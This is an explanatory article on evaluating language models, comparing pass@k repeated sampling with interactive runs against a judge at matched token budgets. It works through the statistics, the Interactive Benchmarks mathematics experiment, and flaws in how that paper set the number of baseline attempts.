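# Pass@k sampling and interactive evaluation compared at a fixed token budget

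## The two protocols and what each one measures

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on hard mathematics problems in two ways that used roughly the same number of tokens. In one, the model made several independent attempts at each problem. In the other, it had a single exchange with a judge that had the answer and replied to the model's questions. The models solved clearly fewer problems with independent attempts, and Yue and colleagues concluded that repeated sampling "can underestimate practical capability when the budget is fixed".

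A language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes computing time, so the computation used for an answer is often measured in tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and get it wrong on another. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely token.

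An evaluation protocol sets how many tries a model gets at a problem, how much text it may write, what help it receives and what counts as success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that scores changed with the token budget, the feedback and the number of submissions. They ask evaluators to report these choices as part of the measurement.

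### Independent attempts and pass@k

An attempt is one complete, independent try at a problem, which the model makes without sight of its other tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

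$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one correct solution.

Papers that use pass@k usually cite *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model. That paper credits the metric to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which presented a system that turned pseudocode into C++ and reported its "success rate at B", the share of test programs it got right within B rounds of compiling and running. Chen and colleagues contributed the estimator that most later work uses.

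An estimator is necessary because nobody knows p. The crude method is to draw k attempts and see whether any is right, which gives a very noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of attempts per problem (200, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts from the n that contain no correct attempt. Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 4. There are 210 ways to pick four attempts, and 70 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 70/210, or 0.667. The shortcut of putting the observed rate of 2/10 straight into the first formula gives 0.590. Chen and colleagues proved that their estimator is right on average for any n of at least k, and showed that the shortcut comes out too low. This happens because (1 − p)^k is a convex curve,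 so an underestimate of p adds more to the failure probability than an equally large overestimate takes away.

The estimator is right on average but can still be imprecise. When n equals k, it returns 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, just as the crude method does. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports that model rankings become unstable as k approaches n. A model's pass@k score also depends on its sampling settings. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help more when k is large.

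Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, so it requires a way to recognise a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. For programs, the checker can be the tests. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list lie within a given distance of each other. A model writes code that compares only neighbouring numbers. The code passes three tests but fails on the list 1, 5, 1.2, where the two close numbers are not adjacent, so the attempt counts as wrong. For a mathematics problem with a known result, the checker compares the attempt with the answer key, which the evaluator has but a person with a new problem does not.

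A faulty checker is more likely to produce a false success as k grows. If it accepts wrong answers at a rate f, the probability of a false success in N attempts at a problem is 1 − (1 − f)^N under the worst-case bound of McFadyen and colleagues. At f = 1%, that is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

### Unequal difficulty

The average success rate of single attempts does not determine pass@k. The table gives pass@k for three hypothetical tests, and the model gets 25% of its attempts right on each.

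| Success rates in the test | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem has p = 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.684 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Half have p = 0.5, half have p = 0 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Half have p = 0.49, half have p = 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.380 | 0.486 | 0.536 | 0.574 | 0.817 |

The model scores the same on both tests at k = 1. At k = 4 it scores 0.684 on the test where all problems are equally difficult and 0.469 on the test where half the problems are out of reach. More attempts cannot raise the second score above 0.5. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has a nonzero chance of solving in one attempt.

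On the test with p = 0.01 for half its problems, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, but over the first dozen attempts the curve looks much like one that levels off below 1. At k = 8 it is only 0.038 higher than on the test with p = 0, or about two problems in fifty. So a flat pass@k curve at small k is weak evidence that a model cannot solve the remaining problems, since it may solve them only rarely.

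Real benchmarks seem to contain many such problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow gains from repeated sampling to a long tail of single-attempt success rates near zero. Failure on any single problem falls exponentially with k, but the problems in this tail make the benchmark average improve far more slowly. Meir and colleagues derive the same relation. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(α−1), the unsolved share falls like k^(−α) for large k, and α is commonly below 1. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

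The opposite worry at large k is that pass@k rewards luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 distinct values. The untuned base model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 attempts per question, which they attributed to the small number of possible answers. A program that guessed evenly among 30 values would have a pass@8 of 0.24 and a pass@100 of 0.97. A high pass@k at large k is therefore weak evidence of reasoning on problems with short numerical answers. This objection is much weaker when k is small and the range of possible answers is wide.

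### Choosing one attempt

Best-of-N means drawing N attempts and keeping one. If a perfect checker chooses, the score equals pass@N. Any other selector scores at most pass@N, since it can only pick a correct attempt if there is one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the final accuracy as the probability that at least one attempt is correct multiplied by the probability that the selector then submits a correct one.

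The loss at the selection step can be large. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a fine-tuned Codex model, 77.5% of problems had at least one program that passed the tests. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5% of problems, against 37.7% for a single draw. Yang and colleagues had five models each write three programs for each of 100 tasks, then compared ways of selecting one program from the same three. A model that read all three and chose one made 376 correct submissions out of 500, and a rule that kept the program passing the most public examples made 453. Part of that difference came from 61 cases in which the judging step returned no usable choice and keeping an available candidate would have given a correct submission.

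Majority voting needs no checker because the evaluator keeps the final answer that occurs most often. It measures whether the most common answer is correct, while pass@k measures whether any of the k attempts is. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer on 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer on 50%. Pass@10 is 0.97, but the vote becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer as attempts accumulate. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports this divergence for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of mathematics word problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best result from voting or from a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

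Yue and colleagues used pass@k as their baseline, which assumes that a correct attempt is always selected if there is one. Poor selection therefore cannot explain why independent attempts did worse in their comparison. If anything, pass@k overstates what a user without the answer key would get from the same attempts.

### Interactive runs

An interactive run is one multi-turn attempt at a problem in which replies from outside the model can change what it does next. In the runs considered here, the model under test, called the player, gets replies from a judge, which is a model or program that has the reference answer. A round is one question or submission from the player plus the judge's reply. Oracle feedback is feedback that the judge computes from the correct answer or from the tests used for scoring.

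Yue and colleagues define such a run formally. At round t the player has a history

$$h_t=(o_1,a_1,o_2,a_2,\dots,o_t),$$

where each o is an observation, meaning a message from outside, and each a is one of the player's own earlier actions. The player chooses its next action a_t on the basis of h_t, and the judge returns the observation o_{t+1}. Every action has a known cost c(a_t) of zero or more, and the costs may not add up to more than a total budget B:

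$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(a_t)\le B .$$

A run succeeds if the player's final answer matches the reference answer within the budget B, and the score on a test is the average success over its problems. B is a number of rounds if each action counts as 1, or a number of tokens if each action counts as the tokens the player uses on it. These two limits can stop a run at very different points, since a round may take ten tokens or ten thousand.

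The tasks that Yue and colleagues built include situation puzzles, which are short, odd stories with hidden explanations. The player has 20 rounds to ask yes/no questions or submit an explanation, and the judge answers questions only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". A wrong submission uses up a round but doesn't end the game. All six models scored zero on the 46 puzzles when they had to answer from the story alone. When they could ask questions, the best model solved 30.4%. More independent attempts would presumably have helped little, because the story leaves out facts that the explanation depends on.

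In mathematics, the problem statement already determines the answer, so a judge's reply gives the player no information that it could not in principle have worked out alone. The reply can still catch a mistake or confirm a step. An interactive score in mathematics therefore measures both how well a model does mathematics and how well it chooses claims to check and uses the verdicts. Yue and colleagues consider this a merit of the protocol, since a pass@k score records only whether a final answer was right, not how a model changes its approach after an error.

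*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn evaluation, calls a test interactive only if the next input depends on the model's response. MT-Bench, an early benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues, does not meet this criterion because the evaluators fixed the follow-up questions in advance, so a model gets the same second question however it answers the first. In an interactive test, the model might see a new compiler error caused by its debugging suggestion, or a missing requirement brought out by its clarifying question.

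### Serial and parallel allocation

An evaluator with a fixed token budget can use it on one long run (serial allocation) or split it among several shorter independent runs (parallel allocation). McFadyen and colleagues compare the two by dividing a total budget B into k runs of B/k tokens each, for k of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and counting a task as solved if any run submits a correct answer in time. They score the runs by pass@k rather than by a vote because they want to know how much independent restarts help. Also, the output on several of their benchmarks is a changed computer environment or a structured file, and there is no obvious way to vote on these.

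Splitting a fixed token budget across several attempts can lower p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, because p depends on the attempt's length. The formula for pass@k doesn't show this dependence. If one attempt of 10,000 tokens succeeds half the time, five attempts of 2,000 tokens do better only if each succeeds more than about 13% of the time. All five will fail on a problem that needs 5,000 tokens of work before an answer is possible.

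A single longer attempt uses tokens serially, but it isn't interactive because the model receives no outside input while it works. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compares a model that kept refining its own answer with majority voting over parallel attempts on difficult science questions. At matched budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, refinement scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher. Because the parallel answer was chosen by vote, the result is only weak evidence of how serial work compares with pass@k.

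Parallel sampling and interaction can be combined. When Brown and colleagues sampled a model up to 250 times on real software bugs, each attempt was a complete multi-turn session in which the model used tools to search and edit the code. Counting attempts makes it easy to lose track of how much the model generates. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, point out that plain pass@k disadvantages single-turn methods, because a session with three rounds of code-writing counts as one sample although the model has generated three programs. They prefer pass n@k, the probability of success when the model generates k programs and may submit at most n of them. This equalises the number of programs but not the number of tokens.

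How a protocol allocates tokens and whether it supplies feedback are separate choices. McFadyen and colleagues kept the work serial and varied only the feedback. After each submission, the model was told whether its answer was correct in one condition, and only "Your answer has been saved" in the other. The comparison by Yue and colleagues changes both allocation and feedback. Their pass@k baseline is parallel and has no feedback during the work, while their interactive run is serial and has a judge with access to the answer, so an evaluator cannot tell from the score difference alone which change produced it.

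## The mathematics experiment behind the claim

Yue and colleagues ran their comparison on 52 mathematics problems that experts had selected from Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of questions that specialists wrote to be hard for language models. In one problem, Caesar writes a message in capital letters and spaces, then encodes it using only the seven Roman numerals on a sheet of paper with room for 10,000 characters. The task is to find the maximum length of the message. The sheet can hold 7^10,000 different texts and there are 27^L messages of length L, so L can be at most 5,904.

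The six players, all from 2025, were Grok-4.1-fast from xAI, GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-3-flash from Google, and DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2 from Chinese developers. Grok-4.1-fast also judged every interactive run, including its own.

The rules were the same as for the situation puzzles. A run lasted at most 20 rounds, the judge answered each question with one of the same four replies, and a wrong submission used up one round without ending the run. A player could therefore submit several answers to the same problem and learn after each one whether it was right.

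For the baseline, each model made k independent attempts at the same problems, with k chosen so that the attempts together used about as many tokens as one interactive run. The value of k ranged from 1 for Grok-4.1-fast to 8 for Qwen3-max.

### Results

The table gives the interactive scores. The numbers of solved problems are calculated from the percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number out of 52.

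| Player | Problems solved | Accuracy | Mean rounds on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 40 | 76.9% | about 8 to 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38 | 73.1% | about 8 to 9 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 31 to 36 | 59.6% to 69.2% | about 8 to 9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 25 | 48.1% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-max | 24 | 46.2% | 5.2 |
| Kimi-k2 | 18 | 34.6% | 7.8 to 10.8 |

Yue and colleagues obtained the ranges for Gemini-3-flash's accuracy and Kimi-k2's rounds by repeating the test with different judges. Grok-4.1-fast was one of those judges and the other settings were the same, so the main results should lie within these ranges, which puts Gemini-3-flash in third place.

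The round counts are easy to misread because they include only the problems each model solved. Qwen3-max has the lowest count, at 5.2 rounds, but it solved fewer than half of the problems. If its 28 unsuccessful runs all went to the 20-round limit, it used about 13 rounds per problem overall. The same assumption gives about 11 for Grok-4.1-fast and 16 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Qwen3-max therefore probably used more rounds in total than Grok-4.1-fast, the best player.

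Yue and colleagues describe the pass@k scores as "roughly 20%-50% lower" than the interactive ones across models, but they do not say whether these are relative percentages or percentage points. Grok-4.1-fast's pass@k score was between 38% and 62% if they are relative, and between 27% and 57% if they are points. Kimi-k2's was between 17% and 28% if they are relative, and less than 15% if they are points.

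The relative reading is more natural. A drop of 50 points is impossible for DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2, since all three started below 50%. But the largest drops could belong to the other three models, so the figure could still be in percentage points. The project's code repository doesn't resolve this. Yue and colleagues say it contains the programs for direct solving, interactive solving and the pass@k baseline, and its front page lists no scores for individual models.

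The gap is large enough to matter in practice on either reading. For Grok-4.1-fast, a 20% relative drop means 32 solved problems instead of 40, and a 50% drop means 20. However, the baseline for this model was a single attempt, so its result doesn't show how interaction compares with repeated sampling.

### A seven-round run

One of the interactive runs that Yue and colleagues published shows what the judge's replies can do. The problem starts with a list of n different whole numbers between −k and k, where n is odd and greater than 1, and k is at least n. On each of n days, you may replace two numbers x and y in the list with x + y and −x − y. The task is to count the starting lists that can't be turned into all zeros.

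For n = 3, the list 1, −1, 5 can be reduced to zeros in three days. On the first day, 1 and −1 become 0 and 0. On the second, 5 and one of the zeros become 5 and −5, and on the third, these two become zeros. The list 1, 2, 3 can't be reduced in three days. In general, a list is impossible to reduce exactly when it contains neither 0 nor a pair of opposite numbers such as 4 and −4.

Once a solver has this rule, the counting is easy. An impossible list has n different absolute values from 1 to k, each with a plus or minus sign, so the number of such lists is

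$$\binom{k}{n}2^n .$$

With n = 3 and k = 3, that is 8 of the 35 possible lists.

The player began by asking the judge whether each of four possible rules was true: (1) a list of odd numbers is always impossible to reduce; (2) a list can be reduced exactly when it contains 0 and sums to zero; (3) any list with a nonzero sum is impossible to reduce; and (4) for n = 3, a list can be reduced exactly when it contains 0. The judge correctly answered "no" each time. The list 1, −1, 5 is a counterexample to all four rules, so the player could have ruled them out itself by working through that one small case.

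In round five the player asked whether a list of positive numbers is always impossible, and the judge said "yes". In round six it proposed the correct rule, that a list can be reduced exactly when it contains 0 or a pair of opposites, and the judge said "yes" again. The player then counted the lists and submitted the formula in round seven. It wrote that the judge's feedback "suggests the exact structural criterion" and gave no proof of the rule.

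The proof is the hard part of the reference solution. It tracks two quantities: X, the number of zeros in the list, and Y, which measures how far the remaining numbers are from cancelling in opposite pairs. If f(i) is the number of times i occurs in the list, then

$$X=f(0),\qquad Y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lvert f(i)-f(-i)\rvert .$$

A list with no zero and no opposite pair has X − Y = −n, and a list of n zeros has X − Y = n. One day's operation can raise X − Y by at most 2, so all n operations must raise it by exactly 2. If X is even before such an operation, it is also even afterward. X starts at 0, so it stays even and cannot reach n, which is odd, and the reduction is therefore impossible.

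The player needed none of this after round six. A single independent attempt could also have reached the right formula by guessing the rule, since the test scores only the final answer. But a model working alone would not have known which of its guesses was right, and might have stopped at one of the first four. The judge clearly did more in this run than mark the final answer, though how far such confirmations account for the higher interactive scores is a separate question.

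The run also shows that the judge needs some mathematical ability. To reply whether a proposed rule about lists is true, a judge needs more than the formula. It has to find the rule in a worked solution or derive it, and it can make mistakes either way. All six replies in this run were correct.

### How precise the scores are

With 52 problems, chance has a large effect on the scores. The standard error of 40 correct out of 52 is

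$$\sqrt{\frac{0.769\times 0.231}{52}}\approx 0.058,$$

or about 6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 86%. This calculation treats the problems as a random sample from a larger pool. Experts chose them, so the interval is only a rough guide to how the models would do on other hard mathematics problems.

Grok-4.1-fast solved two more problems than GPT-5-mini, and DeepSeek-v3.2 solved one more than Qwen3-max. A second run could easily reverse either order. The order of the stronger and weaker models is much less likely to reverse, since GPT-5-mini solved 13 more problems than DeepSeek-v3.2, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors.

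Each model faced the same problems under both protocols, so the comparison between protocols depends on the problems that a model solved under only one of them. Suppose that Grok-4.1-fast solved 40 problems interactively and 32 in the baseline. If the 40 included all of the 32, then it solved eight problems only interactively and none only in the baseline. If the protocols were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If it instead solved 12 problems only interactively and four only in the baseline, the net difference would still be eight, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

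For Kimi-k2, a 20% relative drop, the bottom of the reported range, is only about four problems. That would be weak evidence for a single model, because even if all four favoured interaction, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. A 50% drop, the top of the range, would be nine problems, which would be strong evidence because chance is much less likely to produce a gap that large.

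The pass@k scores were lower across the models, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the six comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same 52 problems. If these happen to include many problems on which a yes/no reply is especially useful, all six gaps will be too large. Testing more problems would help more than additional runs on the same ones.

### Changing the judge

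Yue and colleagues also tested whether the scores depended on the judge. They paired three of the players with several judges, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Grok models, and kept the problems, prompts, temperature and 20-round limit the same.

| Player | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 59.6% | 69.2% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 34.6% | 48.1% | 7 |
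| Kimi-k2 | 32.7% | 38.5% | 3 |

Gemini-3-flash scored highest of the three with every judge. Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge changes the absolute scores but has little effect on the broad ranking. This is clearly right for Gemini-3-flash, but the evidence is weaker for the other two, whose score ranges overlap. DeepSeek-v3.2's lowest score equals Kimi-k2's score in the main experiment. DeepSeek-v3.2's score in that experiment, 48.1%, is at the top of its range, so a different judge might have made it look noticeably weaker.

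It is hard to say how much of this variation the judges caused. A second run with the same judge would probably also give a somewhat different score, because the player would ask different questions. With so few problems, this alone could change the score by several solutions. Repeated runs with each judge would separate the two effects.

The judge also seemed to affect how many questions players needed to solve a problem. All three players tended to need fewer with GPT-5 as the judge and more with DeepSeek or Grok. The average again leaves out unsolved problems, so part of the difference may come from which problems the players solved.

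Unfortunately, this experiment did not include Grok-4.1-fast as a player, even though it had the highest score in the main experiment and was the only player there that judged itself. A model may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than another model's, or it may confirm a mistaken claim because it makes the same mistake in both roles. Either effect could raise or lower its score. Grok-4.1-fast led GPT-5-mini by only two problems, so even a small advantage from self-judging could have put it in first place. Self-judging can't explain the gap between the protocols for the other five models, because none of them judged itself.

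### The paper's other tasks

The mathematics test is the only one of the five tasks in *Interactive Benchmarks* with a token-matched pass@k baseline. For the situation puzzles, Yue and colleagues varied the number of rounds instead. Gemini-3-flash solved 17.4% of the 46 puzzles with five rounds and 30.4% with 20. DeepSeek-v3.2 improved from 4.3% to 15.2% as the round limit rose. Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-max scored low throughout and sometimes did worse with more rounds, because they could not use the extra feedback to ask better questions.

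One of the published puzzles shows how much information the judge has to supply in this task. The narrator shared a bed with two older brothers. One died of illness, and soon afterwards the narrator killed the other. The player had to find out why. After 16 questions, it worked out that the narrator was used to sleeping between his brothers and wanted a body on each side again. It submitted an explanation in which he moved the dead brother to the empty side, and the judge marked it incorrect. The player then asked two more questions, learned that he had cut the body in half, and submitted a correct explanation in the twentieth and last round.

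In the UI2Html task, the player must recreate a web page it can't see, starting from a short text description that another model writes from a screenshot. In each of 20 rounds, it writes a complete version of the page's code and asks one yes/no question, such as whether to add a navigation bar. In a published run with a Reddit page, 14 of the 20 questions got the answer "no".

The choice of judge had a much larger effect here than in mathematics. Yue and colleagues tested four players on 50 screenshots with different judges:

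| Player | Score with qwen-vl-max | Score with gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.06 | 42.20 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 57.22 | 31.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.50 | 30.84 |
| Qwen3-max | 52.64 | 30.40 |

The order of the players is the same in both columns, but changing the judge lowered Grok-4.1-fast's score by 26 points. With qwen-vl-max as judge, only about five points separate the best player from the worst. The experiment changed the models that wrote the initial description and gave the final score along with the judge, so these differences don't show how much the judge's replies matter. A stricter scoring model would lower the scores even if the replies were equally helpful. In mathematics, the reference answer leaves less room for differences in scoring.

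The other two tasks are poker and a repeated trust game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Neither has a correct answer to check several attempts against, so pass@k in its usual form does not apply.

### Versions and limitations

The first version of the paper appeared on 5 March 2026. In its abstract, Yue and colleagues described interactive tests with a judge only in logic and mathematics, and said their results gave "a robust and faithful assessment of model intelligence". A later version added UI2Html and claimed more narrowly that the tests give a more robust assessment of one dimension of intelligence, the ability to decide what information to acquire and how to use it.

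The later version also lists several limitations. The datasets are small, and the token matching counts only the player's tokens, not the judge's tokens or the waiting time. The 20-round limit and the four permitted replies may favour models that happen to suit this format. The score also depends on ordinary mathematical skill, so it doesn't isolate a player's ability to interact.

Yue and colleagues add that models may have seen some of the problems in training, since Humanity's Last Exam is public. This is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison. A model that remembers an answer can give it under either protocol, which would tend to narrow the gap between them.

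They also warn that companies may change the models behind an unchanged name, so a later run might not reproduce the same scores. The code is public, so others can repeat the test with newer models, but the repository's front page lists no such results. Stronger models could show a smaller gap if they solve most of the 52 problems in a single attempt, because interaction could then add little.

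## How the closest-budget rule sets k

The more attempts the baseline gets, the harder it is for interaction to beat it. Yue and colleagues set this number separately for each model. They measured how many tokens the model used on average in one attempt and in one interactive run, then chose the number of attempts whose total cost came closest to that of one run. This closest-budget rule is

$$k^*=\underset{k\in\{1,2,3,\dots\}}{\arg\min}\;\bigl|\,k\cdot\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{attempt}}]-\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{run}}]\,\bigr| ,$$

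where T is a number of tokens and E denotes the average over problems. The result depends only on the cost ratio

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{run}}]}{\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{attempt}}]} .$$

The rule rounds r to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of 1. If a run uses 3.8 times as many tokens as an attempt, the baseline gets four attempts.

| Player | Tokens per interactive run | Tokens per attempt | r | k* | Tokens for k* attempts, relative to one run |
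|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 279.06 | 208.88 | 1.34 | 1 | 25.1% fewer |
| GPT-5-mini | 479.10 | 244.37 | 1.96 | 2 | 2.0% more |
| Kimi-k2 | 3,430.19 | 1,702.38 | 2.01 | 2 | 0.7% fewer |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 6,608.13 | 1,741.48 | 3.79 | 4 | 5.4% more |
| Gemini-3-flash | 3,749.96 | 686.52 | 5.46 | 5 | 8.5% fewer |
| Qwen3-max | 15,802.67 | 1,991.92 | 7.93 | 8 | 0.8% more |

The budgets match closely for most of the models. The exception is Grok-4.1-fast, whose ratio of 1.34 rounds down to a single attempt, so its baseline gets only three quarters of the tokens the interactive run used.

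Budgets differ widely between models. Qwen3-max used 57 times as many tokens per interactive run as Grok-4.1-fast. Differences in tokenization explain little of this gap. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which tests models on school examinations, found that token counts for identical prompts differed by less than 9% between the models it used. The experiment therefore compares the two protocols at a similar token budget for each model, not the models at a common budget.

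The rule also doesn't limit the length of any one attempt or run. McFadyen and colleagues stopped each run when its share of the budget ran out. Here, the average number of tokens used in finished runs determined the budget.

### Rounding error

Rounding changes the number of attempts by at most one half, so for r of at least 1 the relative mismatch is

$$\frac{|k^*-r|}{r}\le\frac{1}{2r} .$$

The mismatch is largest at r = 1.5, where one attempt uses a third too few tokens and two use a third too many. Both are equally close to the budget, so the rule doesn't determine which to choose. The mismatch falls to 20% at r = 2.5 and about 7% at r = 7.5. Rounding is therefore mainly a problem for models whose interactive runs use only slightly more tokens than a single attempt.

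If r is below 1, the baseline still has to make one attempt, so it exceeds the token budget by a fraction 1/r − 1. At r = 0.5, it uses twice as many tokens as the interactive run. None of the six models has an r below 1, but a model could if it normally writes long solutions and can find the answer by asking a judge a few short questions.

An evaluator could instead always round down, so that sampling never gets more tokens than interaction when r is at least 1. But this would give GPT-5-mini, whose ratio is 1.96, only one attempt and about half the tokens of its interactive run. Always rounding up would give Kimi-k2, whose ratio is 2.01, three attempts and 49% more tokens than its interactive run. Rounding up is still useful as a stricter test of interaction, because if interaction wins even then, rounding can't be the reason.

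Interpolation avoids the mismatch. With r = 1.34, the evaluator can make one attempt at every problem and a second attempt at a random 34% of them. The expected cost is then exactly 1.34 attempts per problem. In general, if m is r rounded down and w = r − m, the expected score is

$$(1-w)\,\text{pass@}m+w\,\text{pass@}(m+1) .$$

This doesn't require a special experiment. An evaluator who has drawn several attempts per problem can estimate both scores from them.

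Interpolation also shows how much rounding could have lowered Grok-4.1-fast's score. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A second attempt at 34% of the problems therefore adds at most 8.4 percentage points to the score. The smallest gap for this model that fits the reported range is about 15 points, so rounding explains at most a little over half of it. For Gemini-3-flash, the missing 0.46 of an attempt would add at most about 3 points. Rounding is a real flaw in the comparison for one model, but it can't account for the overall result.

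### Matching on averages

Even when the averages match, the two protocols can divide their tokens differently among problems. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem, and an interactive run uses 1,000 tokens on the first and 9,000 on the second, for an average of 5,000. If an attempt uses 1,000 tokens on either problem, the rule sets k to 5. Sampling then uses five times as many tokens as interaction on the easy problem, where the extra tokens are probably unnecessary, and just over half as many on the hard one.

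Setting k separately for each problem would remove this difference but introduce another bias. Failed interactive runs continue to the 20-round limit, so sampling would get the most attempts on problems where interaction had failed, and very few where the player had made a lucky early guess. An evaluator could reduce the effect of luck by averaging several interactive runs on each problem, but only if the runs differed. Yue and colleagues ran the player and judge at temperature 0, which makes repeated runs nearly the same.

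A few very long runs can also distort the averages. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what reasoning costs in tokens, warns that a small number of hard problems may trigger extremely long chains of reasoning. It also excluded one result from its totals because a model generated 870,000 tokens on a benchmark with reasoning switched off, compared with 48,000 with reasoning on. The likely cause was a malfunction, such as endless repetition.

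With 52 problems, one very long run could change k. If a single interactive run by Qwen3-max had used 200,000 tokens, removing it would lower the average from about 15,800 to 12,200, and the rule would give the baseline six attempts instead of eight. Publishing the median or the full list of run lengths would show whether there was such a run.

### Stopping at the first success

An interactive run ends as soon as the judge accepts an answer, but the closest-budget rule counts the tokens from all k baseline attempts, even if the first one is correct. A sampler that stopped at its first success could use the remaining attempts' tokens on problems it hadn't solved yet.

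If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a sampler that stops at its first success and makes at most m attempts uses on average

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{p}$$

attempts. When p = 0, it uses all m.

In the hypothetical test from earlier, half of the problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0. Four attempts at every problem give a score of 0.469. A sampler that stops early can raise its limit to six attempts within the same budget. It uses an average of 1.97 attempts on the solvable problems and six on the impossible ones, or 3.98 overall. Its score is 0.492, only a small improvement, because most of the attempts saved by stopping early go to the impossible problems.

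The improvement is much larger if every problem has p = 0.25. Four attempts at each problem then solve 68.4% of them. Sampling each problem until an attempt succeeds also takes four attempts on average, and it eventually solves every problem. With a limit of 16 attempts per problem, it takes 3.96 on average and solves 99%.

This could make a considerable difference for Grok-4.1-fast, which got only one attempt. Suppose it solved 32 of the 52 problems on that attempt, near the top of the range that fits the published figures. A second attempt at only the 20 unsolved problems would bring the average to 1.38 attempts per problem, or about 289 tokens if these attempts were of average length. That is 4% more than the interactive run used, much closer than the 25% shortfall in the published comparison. The second attempts would probably solve some more problems, though failed attempts may be longer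 than successful ones, which would raise token use.

Early stopping requires someone to check each attempt before the next one starts, but the judge in the interactive protocol already marks every submission. The attempts also remain independent as long as the model never sees the verdicts. Giving the sampler a stopping signal therefore seems fair, and it would separate the value of knowing when to stop from the value of the judge's other replies.

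### Hidden reasoning

All these calculations take the token counts as given. Yue and colleagues counted only the player's tokens, but that could include or exclude the long chain of reasoning that many models write before their visible reply, which the user may not see. It could also include or exclude the input the model reads, which includes the problem and, in later rounds, the earlier exchange.

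The code in the project's repository, InteractiveBench, calls models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. According to OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, each reply comes with separate counts for input, output, reasoning and cached tokens (input the provider has kept from an earlier request). An evaluator can therefore calculate several different token totals from the same run, and neither the paper nor the repository's front page specifies which one the table uses.

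At the earlier estimate of about 11 rounds per problem, Grok-4.1-fast's 279 tokens come to about 25 per round, roughly the length of one short question, such as those in the seven-round run about lists of numbers. The total can't include all the input, because reading even a 30-token problem 11 times would take 330 tokens, and most of these problems are longer than that.

It probably leaves out hidden reasoning too. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) found that Grok-4.1-fast generated an average of 4,945 tokens per response on four sets of mathematics problems, and 1,866 on MATH-500, the easiest of the four for the model. An average of 209 on problems experts had selected for difficulty is very low by comparison. GPT-5-mini's average of 244 is also low. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiology questions, the same model generated 632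 tokens per question, of which 615 were reasoning.

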